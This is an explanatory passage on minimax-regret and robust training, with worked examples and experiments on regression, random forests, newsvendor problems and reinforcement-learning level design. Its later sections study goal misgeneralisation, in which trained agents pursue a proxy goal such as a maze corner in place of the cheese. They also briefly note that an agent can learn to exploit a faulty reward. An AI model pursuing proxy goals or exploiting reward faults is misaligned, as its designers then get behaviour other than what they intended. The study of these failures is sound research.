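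This approach can't help with the swapped labels, because nothing in a picture indicates which of the two futures it comes from.

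## How is a minimax-regret model trained, and how does it perform on data?

Minimax regret training needs the lowest attainable risk in each environment as well as the model's current loss there, whereas group DRO needs only the current loss. The lowest attainable risk isn't known in advance, so algorithms usually estimate it by training a separate baseline model on each environment and measuring its loss. They differ mainly in how they train these baselines and in how much work remains afterwards.

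### Reweighting and refitting

Agarwal and Zhang turn training into a game between two players, one choosing a model and the other choosing weights on the distributions in the uncertainty set. They assume a procedure that finds the best model for any weighted dataset. The algorithm first uses it to fit a baseline to each distribution alone. It then starts from equal weights and repeats three steps:

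1. Fit a model $f_t$ to the weighted data.
2. Compute the regret of $f_t$ on each distribution.
3. Multiply each distribution's weight by $\exp(\eta\times\text{regret})$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

Suppose the label is $2X$ in one environment and $4X$ in another, and $X$ has mean zero in both, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. With equal weights, the best single slope is 3.6, and its regrets are 2.56 and 0.64. With $\eta=0.1$, the first environment's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the next fit has a slope of 3.54 and regrets of 2.36 and 0.86. The weights eventually settle at 2/3 and 1/3, where the slope is 3.33 and both regrets are 1.78. ERM would give the same slope if the data came in those proportions, so training is in effect a search for the proportions at which ERM minimizes the larger regret.

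The algorithm returns all the fitted models, and one is picked at random for each prediction. If the loss is convex and the class contains every average of its members, the average of the models does at least as well as the random choice. Otherwise, choosing at random can do better than any single model. For example, when 0.3 and 0.6 are the only predictions allowed for the constant and the coin, the best single choice has a worst regret of 0.03, but using 0.6 one time in eight lowers the worst expected regret to 0.026. Agarwal and Zhang treat choosing one model and choosing at random among several as equivalent problems, which isn't true without some such convexity.

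After $T$ rounds, the worst regret in the sample exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal W|}{T}},$$

where $B$ is the largest weight on any example and $|\mathcal W|$ is the number of distributions. Agarwal and Zhang suggest $T=n^2$, which makes this error shrink like $1/n$. With 1,000 samples, ten distributions and weights up to 2, that means a million rounds, and the error is at most

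$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx0.006.$$

Every round is a full training run, so the method needs a million training runs on top of the ten baselines. Twice as much data would require four times as many rounds, each on a larger dataset. Fewer rounds would be enough in the general case, because the sampling error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$ and a number of rounds proportional to $n$ gives an optimisation error of the same order. But even a thousand full training runs would be infeasible for a large network.

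### Learning the baselines during training

Zhang and colleagues replace the full training runs with small gradient steps. The simplest version of their method first trains a baseline model on each of the $m$ environments, then estimates each baseline's risk on fresh examples, and finally trains the shared model with these estimates held fixed. This version requires choosing the number of steps in advance and produces no usable shared model until the last stage.

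A second version trains all $m+1$ models at the same time. Each round draws one example from every environment. Each baseline model takes a step on its own environment's example, and the shared model takes a step on the weighted combination. The algorithm then estimates the regret in each environment by subtracting the baseline's loss on the example from the shared model's loss. If the shared model's loss is 0.7 and the baseline's is 0.4, the estimated regret is 0.3, and the environment gains weight relative to those with smaller differences.

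Early estimates of regret are too low on average, because a half-trained baseline still has a higher risk than the best model. Standard convergence proofs assume unbiased estimates, so they don't apply. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks fast enough for the optimisation error after $t$ rounds to fall like $\sqrt{(\log m)/t}$, up to further logarithmic factors. The proof requires convex risks, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

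The experiments compared the second version with the refitting algorithm on two datasets, using linear classifiers. The first dataset was synthetic, with six environments in which 5% to 30% of the labels were flipped. The second was Adult, a census dataset of 48,842 people, divided into six groups by race and gender, and the task was to predict income. The experiments also included a variant for environments of unequal size, which targets a weighted regret. The times are in seconds.

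| Data | Target for the worst regret | Refitting | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.05 | 1,470.5 | 255.0 |
| Adult | 0.03 | 141.6 | 20.4 |
| Synthetic, unequal sizes | 0.12 (weighted) | 78.5 | 20.3 |

With 100,000 synthetic examples per environment, the refitting algorithm reached the target in under half an hour. The theoretical setting $T=n^2$ would have meant at least ten billion rounds, which is far more than this problem required.

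The comparison with group DRO went roughly as the theory predicts. On the synthetic data, group DRO had lower risk in the two environments with the most label noise, and minimax regret had lower risk in the other four. On Adult, group DRO did slightly better in three groups with high risk. Each method does well by its own standard, so these results don't make either one better overall. Group DRO was faster because it trains only one model instead of seven.

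When environments differ in size, taking one example from each per round wastes data because training stops once the smallest environment runs out. The variant for unequal sizes draws larger batches from the larger environments and multiplies their regrets by a larger factor, as scaled MRO does for distributions with less sampling error. In the synthetic test, sizes ranged from 5,000 to 30,000, so the smallest environment had a factor of 1 and the largest a factor of 2.4. This variant had lower risk than the unweighted method in the five larger environments and nearly the same risk in the smallest.

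### Known groups and a kidney-transplant test

If the data come in known groups and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, Mo and colleagues use a faster method that fits each group's baseline once and keeps it fixed. The worst regret is still hard to minimize because it has a kink wherever two groups tie for worst, and the solution usually lies at such a kink. A method that follows only the worst group's gradient tends to jump back and forth across it.

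Their algorithm therefore looks at every group's regret $Q_k$ and gradient $\nabla_k$ at each step. It chooses non-negative weights $\gamma_k$ that sum to one by maximising

$$\sum_k\gamma_kQ_k-\frac1{2L}\Big\|\sum_k\gamma_k\nabla_k\Big\|^2,$$

and then moves the parameters by $-\frac1L\sum_k\gamma_k\nabla_k$. Here $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the risks. The first term favors groups with high regret. The second penalises weights that produce a large combined gradient, so groups whose gradients point in opposite directions tend to share the weight.

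In the example with slopes 2 and 4, $L$ is 8. At a slope of 3.6, the two gradients are 3.2 and −3.2, and the best weights are 0.875 and 0.125. The combined gradient is 2.4, so the slope changes by $-2.4/8$ to 3.3, close to the solution of 3.33. In general, each step multiplies the bound on the squared distance to the solution by $(L-\mu)/(L+\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature. If $L$ is ten times $\mu$, fifty steps reduce the bound on the squared distance by a factor of more than 20,000.

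Mo and colleagues first tested the method in simulations with 100 training groups of 1,000 examples each and 10,000 test groups. Each group had its own linear relation between inputs and label. They compared minimax regret with pooled ERM, group DRO and maximin, which subtracts the risk of always predicting zero, and changed one thing at a time. Pooled ERM's worst regret rose when one kind of group became rare in training. Group DRO's worst regret rose when the noise differed more between groups, and maximin became unstable when they added the same amount to every coefficient. Minimax regret stayed stable in all three tests and had the lowest worst regret, which is the quantity it minimises. Each of the other methods also did best, or nearly best, on its own criterion.

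The results on real data are less favorable. Mo and colleagues used records from 100 American transplant centers, covering 41,799 patients who had died or whose transplanted kidney had failed. The task was to predict the time until death or kidney failure from facts about the patient and donor. They set aside 100 patients per center for testing and repeated the split 30 times. On the original data, all four methods had similar worst regrets, with pooled ERM slightly better than the rest.

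The methods performed differently only after the researchers altered the data of the center with the largest sum of regression residuals. When they added noise to its outcomes, the worst regret of group DRO rose much faster than that of the other methods. When they changed the relation between inputs and outcome at that center, pooled ERM and maximin got considerably worse. Minimax regret did as well as the alternatives or better throughout. These results confirm that the methods fail in the ways the theory predicts, but on the original records there was no reason to prefer minimax regret to ERM. The differences between these centers may be too small for the choice of objective to matter.

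### Refitting the leaves of a random forest

Freni and colleagues apply worst-case training to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A regression tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts one number in each. Normally that number is the average label of the training examples in the leaf, so each leaf can be set independently. Under a worst-case objective, the best value for each leaf depends on the others, because all the leaf values affect which environment has the highest risk.

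The simplest version grows the trees as usual, keeps the leaves where they are and recomputes only the numbers. For squared error, it looks for the leaf values $\theta$ and the smallest bound $z$ such that

$$\hat R_e(\theta)\le z\quad\text{for every environment } e.$$

Each constraint is a convex quadratic in $\theta$, so standard solvers can find the optimum. For regret, the only change is that the bound becomes $z+c_e$, where $c_e$ is the lowest attainable risk in environment $e$ and must be estimated.

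If a leaf contains no examples from the worst environment, its value may have no influence on the objective over some range. The method then stays near the value in the original forest. Freni and colleagues also tried choosing the splits with the worst case in mind, by updating either the two new leaves or all leaves after each split. The following results are for squared error, not regret, in a simulation with three environments and 1,000 training examples:

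| Method | Worst squared error | Pooled squared error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| Leaf values refitted afterwards | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| New leaves updated at each split | 18.06 | 14.71 | 7.27 |
| All leaves updated at each split | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |
| Best possible for the worst case | 16.58 | 13.92 | – |

Refitting afterwards gets nearly all of the gain for a small part of the computing time. (One figure is slightly below the theoretical optimum because the test sample is finite.)

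Freni and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for regret in further simulations, where they drew a random function for each environment. This is expected because the noise variance was the same in every environment, and the two criteria then agree if the model is flexible enough. So these simulations show that the algorithm works, but not whether subtracting a baseline helps.

The results on real data are again for squared error. The California housing dataset covers 20,640 small areas in the 1990 census, and the model predicts each area's median house value. Freni and colleagues took the 25 largest counties, trained on 20 and tested on the other five, repeating this for five separate sets of test counties. The refitted forest had the lowest worst-county error in four of the five sets, and three of those improvements over the ordinary forest were statistically significant. In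 one of those four sets, the error fell from 0.765 to 0.586, but in the remaining set it rose from 0.525 to 0.653.

In 200 random choices of five test counties, the refitted forest beat the ordinary one 126 times. The reported $p$-value of 0.0001 probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats the choices as independent although they all come from the same 25 counties. Still, this is a gain on counties left out of training, which the kidney data did not show for minimax regret. Group DRO with a neural network did worse than the ordinary forest in all five sets, but this is only weak evidence about the objective because the type of model changed too.

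### When the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball

The methods so far require a list of environments. With a single dataset, a common choice is a ball around it in *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_\pi\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\|x-y\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Each $\pi$ is a plan that specifies how much probability moves from $x$ to $y$, and the order $p\ge1$ sets how heavily long moves count. Moving every example by 1 gives a distance of 1 for any $p$. Moving 1% of the examples by 100 also gives a distance of 1 for $p=1$, but 10 for $p=2$. The ball of radius $\delta$ contains all distributions within distance $\delta$ of the training data. Unlike distributions obtained by importance weighting, these can include examples that the training distribution never produces.

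Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, find that minimax regret over such a ball often changes little or nothing. Estimating a mean under squared error shows why. The regret of an estimate $\theta$ is its squared distance from the true mean. Within the ball, the mean can lie up to $\delta$ above or below the sample mean $\bar x$, so the worst regret is

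$$(|\theta-\bar x|+\delta)^2.$$

The best choice is $\theta=\bar x$ for every radius, which is also the ERM solution. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the minimax-regret and ERM solutions coincide for all strictly convex quadratic losses when $p\ge2$. For other smooth losses with a single ERM solution, the minimax-regret solution moves away from it by an amount that shrinks faster than $\delta$, while the DRO solution typically moves in proportion to $\delta$. In these cases, a developer who worries about small shifts may as well use ERM. If several models tie under ERM, the developer can use minimax regret to choose among them.

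The criteria come apart when the loss has kinks or the ball is large. The standard example is a newsvendor who must order papers before knowing the demand. Suppose a paper costs 0.1 and sells for 2, and the vendor knows only that demand will be between 90 and 110. DRO guards against the lowest profit, which occurs at a demand of 90, so it orders 90. Under minimax regret, each missed sale costs 1.9 and each unsold paper costs 0.1. Balancing the two extremes gives

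$$1.9\,(110-\theta)=0.1\,(\theta-90)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta=109.$$

If a paper cost 1.9 instead, minimax regret would give an order of 91, while DRO would still give 90. So minimax regret can lead to a larger or smaller order than ERM, depending on whether ordering too many or too few papers is more expensive.

Fiechtner and Blanchet give an example in which DRO's caution can lower earnings. It uses the same prices, normally distributed demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and a ball of radius 10 with $p=2$. With a sample of 1,000, the ERM order is 116.60 papers and the DRO order is 111.54. The ERM order earns more under most of the normal distributions in the ball, and its advantage there is larger than the DRO order's advantage under the rest.

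Computing the worst regret is harder than computing the worst risk. For a given decision, one has to find both a distribution in the ball and a rival decision that does much better on it. The worst distribution for a fixed rival can be easy to find, but the search over rivals may have many local peaks. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that evaluating the worst regret is NP-hard even when the loss is the maximum of several linear functions and $p=1$. The corresponding DRO problem is tractable because it involves no rival. The single-product newsvendor problem is an exception. Its search has one peak among smaller orders and one among larger orders, so there is a polynomial-time algorithm for every finite $p$.

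*Ex-post regret* is easier to work with. It compares the decision with the best one for each outcome separately. Minimizing its worst case is formally a DRO problem with a different loss, but noise counts toward the regret again. Someone who saw the coin first would predict it perfectly, so predicting 0.5 has an ex-post regret of 0.25, even though no prediction made in advance does better.

For losses that are maxima of linear functions, Fiechtner and Blanchet give a convex approximation that applies when no term multiplies the decision by the uncertain quantity. Its value never exceeds the ex-post regret, and its error is at most proportional to $\delta$. In newsvendor and portfolio experiments, the approximation stayed close to the exact solution wherever they could compute one. These experiments used decision problems with few variables, so they give only indirect evidence about training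 predictive models.

### When a baseline is too high or too low

If the estimated baseline for an environment is too high, the model's regret there looks smaller than it is, and training gives that environment too little weight. A baseline that is too low has the opposite effect. An error that is the same in every environment doesn't affect training, because it shifts every regret by the same amount.

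To see how much damage unequal errors can do, let $u_e$ be the estimated baseline minus the true one. Training then minimises the largest value of $\text{Regret}_e(f)-u_e$. The argument that limited the worst regret of DRO's model when the noise floors were nearly equal also works here. With $\text{Regret}_\star$ again the lowest achievable worst regret, it gives

$$\max_e\text{Regret}_e(\hat f)\ \le\ \text{Regret}_\star+\max_eu_e-\min_eu_e.$$

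Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for their staged method. The bound is the optimisation error plus twice the largest weighted baseline error.

Suppose the baseline for the constant is right and the one for the coin is too high by $u$, where a negative $u$ means it is too low. The selected prediction is then $0.3-1.25u$. If the coin's baseline is 0.08 too high, the prediction falls to 0.2 and the regret on the coin rises from 0.04 to 0.09. If it is 0.08 too low, the prediction rises to 0.4 and the regret on the constant rises to 0.09. In the extreme case, setting both baselines to zero gives DRO's choice of 0.5.

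Errors in the baseline are largest for environments with few examples, and their direction depends on how one measures the baseline. In a linear regression with ten coefficients, noise of variance 1 and 50 examples, the fitted model's loss on those examples averages 0.8, because the model has partly fitted the noise. Its loss on new labels for the same inputs averages 1.2. The lowest achievable expected loss is 1, so the first measure is too low by 0.2 and the second too high by 0.2. With 5,000 examples, either error is only 0.002. Using training losses as baselines therefore tends to give small environments too much weight, and using held-out losses tends to give them too little.

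Large neural networks are an extreme case of the first error. If the baseline network memorises its whole training set, its training loss is near zero in every environment. Subtracting that loss changes almost nothing, so training on regret becomes nearly the same as group DRO.

The same problem affects evaluation, because regret can't be reported without a baseline. When Zhang and colleagues timed the algorithms on environments of unequal size, they left out the Adult dataset because it had too few examples to estimate the lowest risks accurately. Its smallest group had 364 people for training. This is a serious practical limit, since small groups are often the reason for using a robust method.

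### One reference model for language-model data

Training a baseline for every environment becomes expensive when there are many environments or the models are large. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cheaper objective for this case, which compares the model with a single reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ everywhere:

$$\min_f\ \max_e\ \big[R_e(f)-R_e(f_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The approach comes from DoReMi, a 2023 method by Xie, Pham and colleagues that sped up language model pretraining by choosing the mixture of training data. Here an environment is a type of text, such as encyclopedia articles or computer code.

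Suppose a partly trained model has a loss of 3.0 on web pages and 2.0 on code, and a finished reference model has losses of 2.9 and 1.2. Group DRO would put more weight on web pages, where the loss is higher. But the excess loss is only 0.1 on web pages and 0.8 on code, which suggests that the model has much more left to learn about code. Some text is hard for any model to predict, and the reference model's losses show where this is the case without a separate model for each type of text.

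However, the reference is not the best model for each type of text, so its own regret inflates the baselines. The inflation is largest on the types where the reference is weakest, and training will tend to neglect those types. Zhang and colleagues mention the model with the lowest average risk as a possible reference. If it comes from the same class as the model in training, this choice defeats the purpose, because the exact solution of the robust objective is then the reference again, or another model with the same average risk. The reference has an excess loss of zero everywhere, so a model with a lower worst excess loss would have to beat it in every environment. Such a model would then also have a lower average risk, which is impossible. In the example with slopes 2 and 4, the reference and the solution both have a slope of 3.6, while true minimax regret gives 3.33.

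Excess loss can still be useful for choosing data, because the argument is about the exact optimum and language-model training normally stops well before that. The excess losses along the way can indicate where more data would help. But any benefit comes from the course of training or the choice of reference, and the guarantees for minimax regret don't cover it.

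## Does minimax regret keep reinforcement-learning agents on the intended goal?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its *return* is the total reward it collects in one attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A task can have many versions, called *levels*, such as mazes with different walls. Krueger and colleagues used V-REx to train robots in two fixed environments, but a program that generates levels can supply as many as training needs.

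Regret carries over with the sign reversed, because a high return is good and a high risk is bad. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, then

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\theta(\pi')-V_\theta(\pi).$$

### The mouse and the cheese

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in nearly all training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets almost as much reward as one that goes to the cheese, so training may produce either. If the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse still finds its way through the maze, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

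In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy keeps its capabilities in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a *proxy goal*, which matched the intended goal in training and no longer does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalised the idea and distinguished it from a loss of capability, such as a mouse bumping into walls. It also showed that agents trained on Procgen, a set of randomly generated games designed to encourage robust generalisation, still failed on slightly modified versions. More varied training levels reduced the problem, but it is hard to know which variations matter.

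### Choosing levels by regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed choosing levels according to the agent's regret. The designer supplies an environment with adjustable settings, such as the positions of the walls and the goal. An adversary picks the settings that maximise the agent's regret, while the agent learns to reduce it.

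An adversary that minimises the agent's return does best by walling off the goal. No policy can earn anything in such a level, so the agent learns nothing from it and the regret is zero. Return-minimising adversaries overweight unsolvable levels much as group DRO overweights environments with a very high noise floor. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the mouse with these adversaries, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable under most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the levels their generator produced with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

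To estimate regret, Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, the antagonist, in the same levels as the main agent, the protagonist. The adversary's score is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. If solving a level quickly earns more, this score favors the easiest levels that the protagonist still fails. Suppose the protagonist earns 0 in two mazes, while the antagonist earns 0.9 in a short one and 0.5 in a long one. The short maze has the higher regret, so the adversary favors it until the protagonist learns to solve it, and then favors the long one.

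They call the method PAIRED and prove that the protagonist has minimax regret at equilibrium, provided that the adversary and antagonist are *jointly* playing their best response. The mouse example shows why this condition matters. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist always go to the corner, and the adversary always puts the cheese there. If only the adversary changes and moves the cheese, both agents fail and the estimated regret stays at zero. If only the antagonist changes and learns to follow the cheese, it gains nothing, because the cheese is still in the corner. Since neither change helps on its own, training could settle there with the protagonist still pursuing the wrong goal. If both changed together, the antagonist would reach the moved cheese while the protagonist went to the corner, and the estimated regret would rise.

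Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every solvable level, provided such a policy exists and successes and failures are far enough apart in value. Suppose successes are worth 0.8 to 1 and failures 0 to 0.1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.2 in any level, while a policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there.

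In tests on human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. These tests measured capability, because the intended goal was never ambiguous.

### Two theorems about revealing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues connect this method to goal misgeneralisation by defining two classes of level. In an *ordinary* level (the paper's term is "non-distinguishing"), every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a *revealing* level ("distinguishing"), at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than some constant $C$. One such policy is enough because others may happen to take the mouse over the cheese on its way to the corner.

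Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is revealing, that a larger share $\beta$ is revealing in later use, and that all other levels are ordinary. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so assume it can produce any policy whose objective value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Theorem 1 concerns the usual objective, the average return over training levels. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can produce a policy that, in later use, is optimal for the proxy goal but falls short of the best true return by more than $\beta C$. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in revealing ones, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

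By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value has an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best on *every* distribution of levels. The proof relies on the policy seeing which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally in each level, so the minimax regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and so its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ however the levels are weighted. This is the favourable case $\text{Regret}_\star=0$ in Agarwal and Zhang's bounds.

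Suppose revealing levels make up 1% of training and 90% of later use. Reaching the cheese gives a return of 1, however long it takes, and the corner-seeking mouse never reaches it in revealing levels. Its average return is 0.99 in training and 0.10 in later use. Maximizing average training return with a tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows this mouse. But its worst regret, in revealing levels, is 1, so minimax regret with the same tolerance rules it out and requires a mouse that reaches the cheese at least 99% of the time in every level.

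The same tolerance is much stricter under minimax regret. If the mouse finds the cheese in revealing levels with probability $q$ and always succeeds in ordinary ones, its average loss is $0.01(1-q)$ and its worst regret is $1-q$. Average-return training would therefore need a tolerance of 0.0001 to force $q$ up to 0.99, while minimax regret needs only 0.01. Because the mistake hardly affects the average, the theorems show that the usual objective takes a hundred times more precision to give the same protection, not that it has the wrong optimum here.

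Theorem 1 also proves only that a misgeneralising policy is allowed, so training may not find one. Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that always finds the worst levels, but the paper proves that a slightly imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only slightly.

### What happened in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three kinds of randomly generated maze, each 13 squares by 13:

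- In Cheese in the Corner, revealing levels place the cheese at random.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square in ordinary levels and have separate positions in revealing ones. The proxy goal is the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

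The baseline, *domain randomisation*, trains on levels drawn at random from the training distribution. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods that use a stored collection of levels instead of PAIRED's trained adversary. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores those with the highest regret and trains only on them. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it has trained on and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

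Each regret-based method used one of two estimators. The *oracle* estimator computes the best possible return in a level exactly, using a search algorithm written for these mazes. The *max-latest* estimator instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. Both subtract the current policy's average return.

Domain randomisation misgeneralised in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until revealing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. At 1% in Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese, and some methods did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust combination, and performed well in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

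With the paper's settings, domain randomisation draws roughly 1.6 million levels in a run of 200 million steps, and only about 16 of them would be revealing. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, but once it finds a revealing one, it can fill its collection with edited copies.

The low scores seem to reflect pursuit of the wrong goal. The failing mice still did well in ordinary levels, and in revealing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomisation in the two cheese environments, but extra training does not explain their better results. In Cheese on a Dish, extending domain randomisation from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion eventually fixed the behaviour at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares the longer runs still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

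How often domain randomisation fails depends partly on the design of the test. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When each position was encoded once, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even at small shares. The 1% and 10% thresholds therefore describe results in these mazes and are not estimates for other tasks.

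The exception among the regret-based methods was ACCEL with the max-latest estimator, which did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce, a mouse rarely opens all three quickly by chance. If it has never opened more than one chest in a level, and now opens one on average, the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is about two chests. The estimator therefore undervalues the revealing levels. ACCEL was affected more than PLR, probably because its edits also create more of the levels that the estimator overrates.

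### Generating revealing levels and rewarding them correctly

The theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose. PLR can replay a revealing level only after drawing it at random, and with no revealing levels in training, neither PLR nor the main version of ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. With both estimators, this version filled its collection with revealing levels even when the training distribution had none.

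So the designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal, but the possible edits must include the feature that separates it from the true goal. If the program could never move the cheese, searching would never reveal that the mouse was following the corner. Even a limited range of edits can help, though. In one test, the training levels that distinguished the two goals kept the cheese within a small region around the corner, and the researchers tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Regret-based methods succeeded in some of these cases, while domain randomisation scored poorly for every size of region.

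The reward must also be right in the revealing levels. This is hard to ensure because these levels are unusual, and designers often get the reward wrong in unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating the goal as uncertain in those levels. Minimax regret may make this problem worse. If a faulty reward gives 10 points for standing on some odd square, an agent that ignores the square has a large regret in levels that contain it. The adversary will then select those levels until the agent learns to exploit the fault.

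### When regret can't fall any further

Theorem 2 also assumes that the policy observes the level. Otherwise, two levels may look identical but require different actions, in which case no policy has zero regret in both. The regret that remains under the best policy is called *irreducible*.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how minimax regret can stall learning. Suppose some levels are T-shaped corridors with the goal hidden at the left or right end, and the reward is 1 for the correct end and −1 for the other. An agent that guesses has an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1, and it can't do better in both versions. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, so an agent that fails them all has a regret of only 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the corridors, where the agent has nothing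 left to learn, and the agent may never see a maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to this situation by adding a term to the tolerance. The term is the lowest achievable worst regret minus the lowest achievable average regret on the levels used later. If those levels are all mazes, the term is $1-0=1$. The guarantee then allows a loss of 1 when only 0.9 can be lost, so it doesn't limit the loss.

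Beukman and colleagues repair minimax regret by applying it in stages. The first stage finds a minimax-regret policy. Each later stage keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels chosen so far, removes those levels from the adversary's options and minimises the worst regret over the rest. The later stages never raise the worst regret over all levels, and at each stage the worst regret over the remaining levels stays the same or falls.

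In one test, the agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers. In some levels the answer is visible, and the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In the rest the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing in a hidden-answer level has an expected return of about −9.7, so the irreducible regret is about 19.7, while the regret in a visible-answer level can't exceed 2. PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on hidden-answer levels and failed when the answer was visible. The staged method, ReMiDi, always pulled the correct lever when the answer was visible. When it was hidden, both methods were right about once in 64 attempts.

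Ordinary regret-based training doesn't always collapse in this way. In another test, the adversary could blindfold the agent. PLR trained the agent almost exclusively on blindfolded levels, but it still solved many normal mazes. Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to contain irreducible regret and say that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observation sequences are possible in which levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their small environments, but it may be impractical elsewhere.

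### Estimating regret without the best policy

The oracle in the mouse experiments works because a computer can solve a small maze exactly. In most tasks nobody knows the best policy, so methods rely on estimates. A common one, MaxMC, takes the highest return $R_{\max}$ so far in a level and subtracts the return that the agent's own value network predicts at each of the $T$ steps:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big).$$

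Here $V(o_t)$ is the network's prediction from the observation at step $t$. Another measure, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which outcomes exceed the network's predictions.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked these estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task, using 2,500 levels spread evenly across the range of success rates. MaxMC correlated slightly with the agent's success rate and not at all with whether the agent could still learn from the level. Positive value loss was only a little better. Much of the training therefore went to levels that the agent had already mastered. They suspect that the estimates fail because the value network predicts poorly when the robot sees little of its surroundings.

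They instead score a level by its *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. In four domains, training on high-scoring levels produced more robust agents than training with PLR or domain randomisation, as measured by success on the solvable levels where each agent did worst. In the single-robot version, an oracle that ranked solvable levels by $1-p$, which is close to true regret, did about as well as learnability. This suggests that the weakness is in the regret estimates, not in regret itself. The learnability score as defined applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

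However, learnability may be poor at identifying levels that expose the wrong goal. Suppose the corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese once in 100 attempts at such a level. The level's learnability score is 0.0099, about 25 times lower than that of a level the mouse solves half the time. The max-latest estimator would rank the revealing level first, with a score of 0.99 compared with 0.5 for the half-solved level. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in the revealing level, both methods score it zero and it looks unsolvable, although its true regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether learnability-based training remedies goal misgeneralisation.

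Later work mostly aims to speed up learning. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the learnability score because exact regret is intractable. *PACE* (2026) argues that regret measures what an agent could learn in principle, so it tends to select levels that are currently too hard for the agent. PACE instead scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters. A level the agent can't yet learn from would score low on this measure too, even if it were the one that exposed a proxy goal.

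### Regret for language-model agents

Researchers now use the same ideas to train language models. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) sets up a game between a creator that writes prompts and a solver that answers them. The creator selects prompts with high estimated regret and generates variations on them, much as ACCEL edits mazes.

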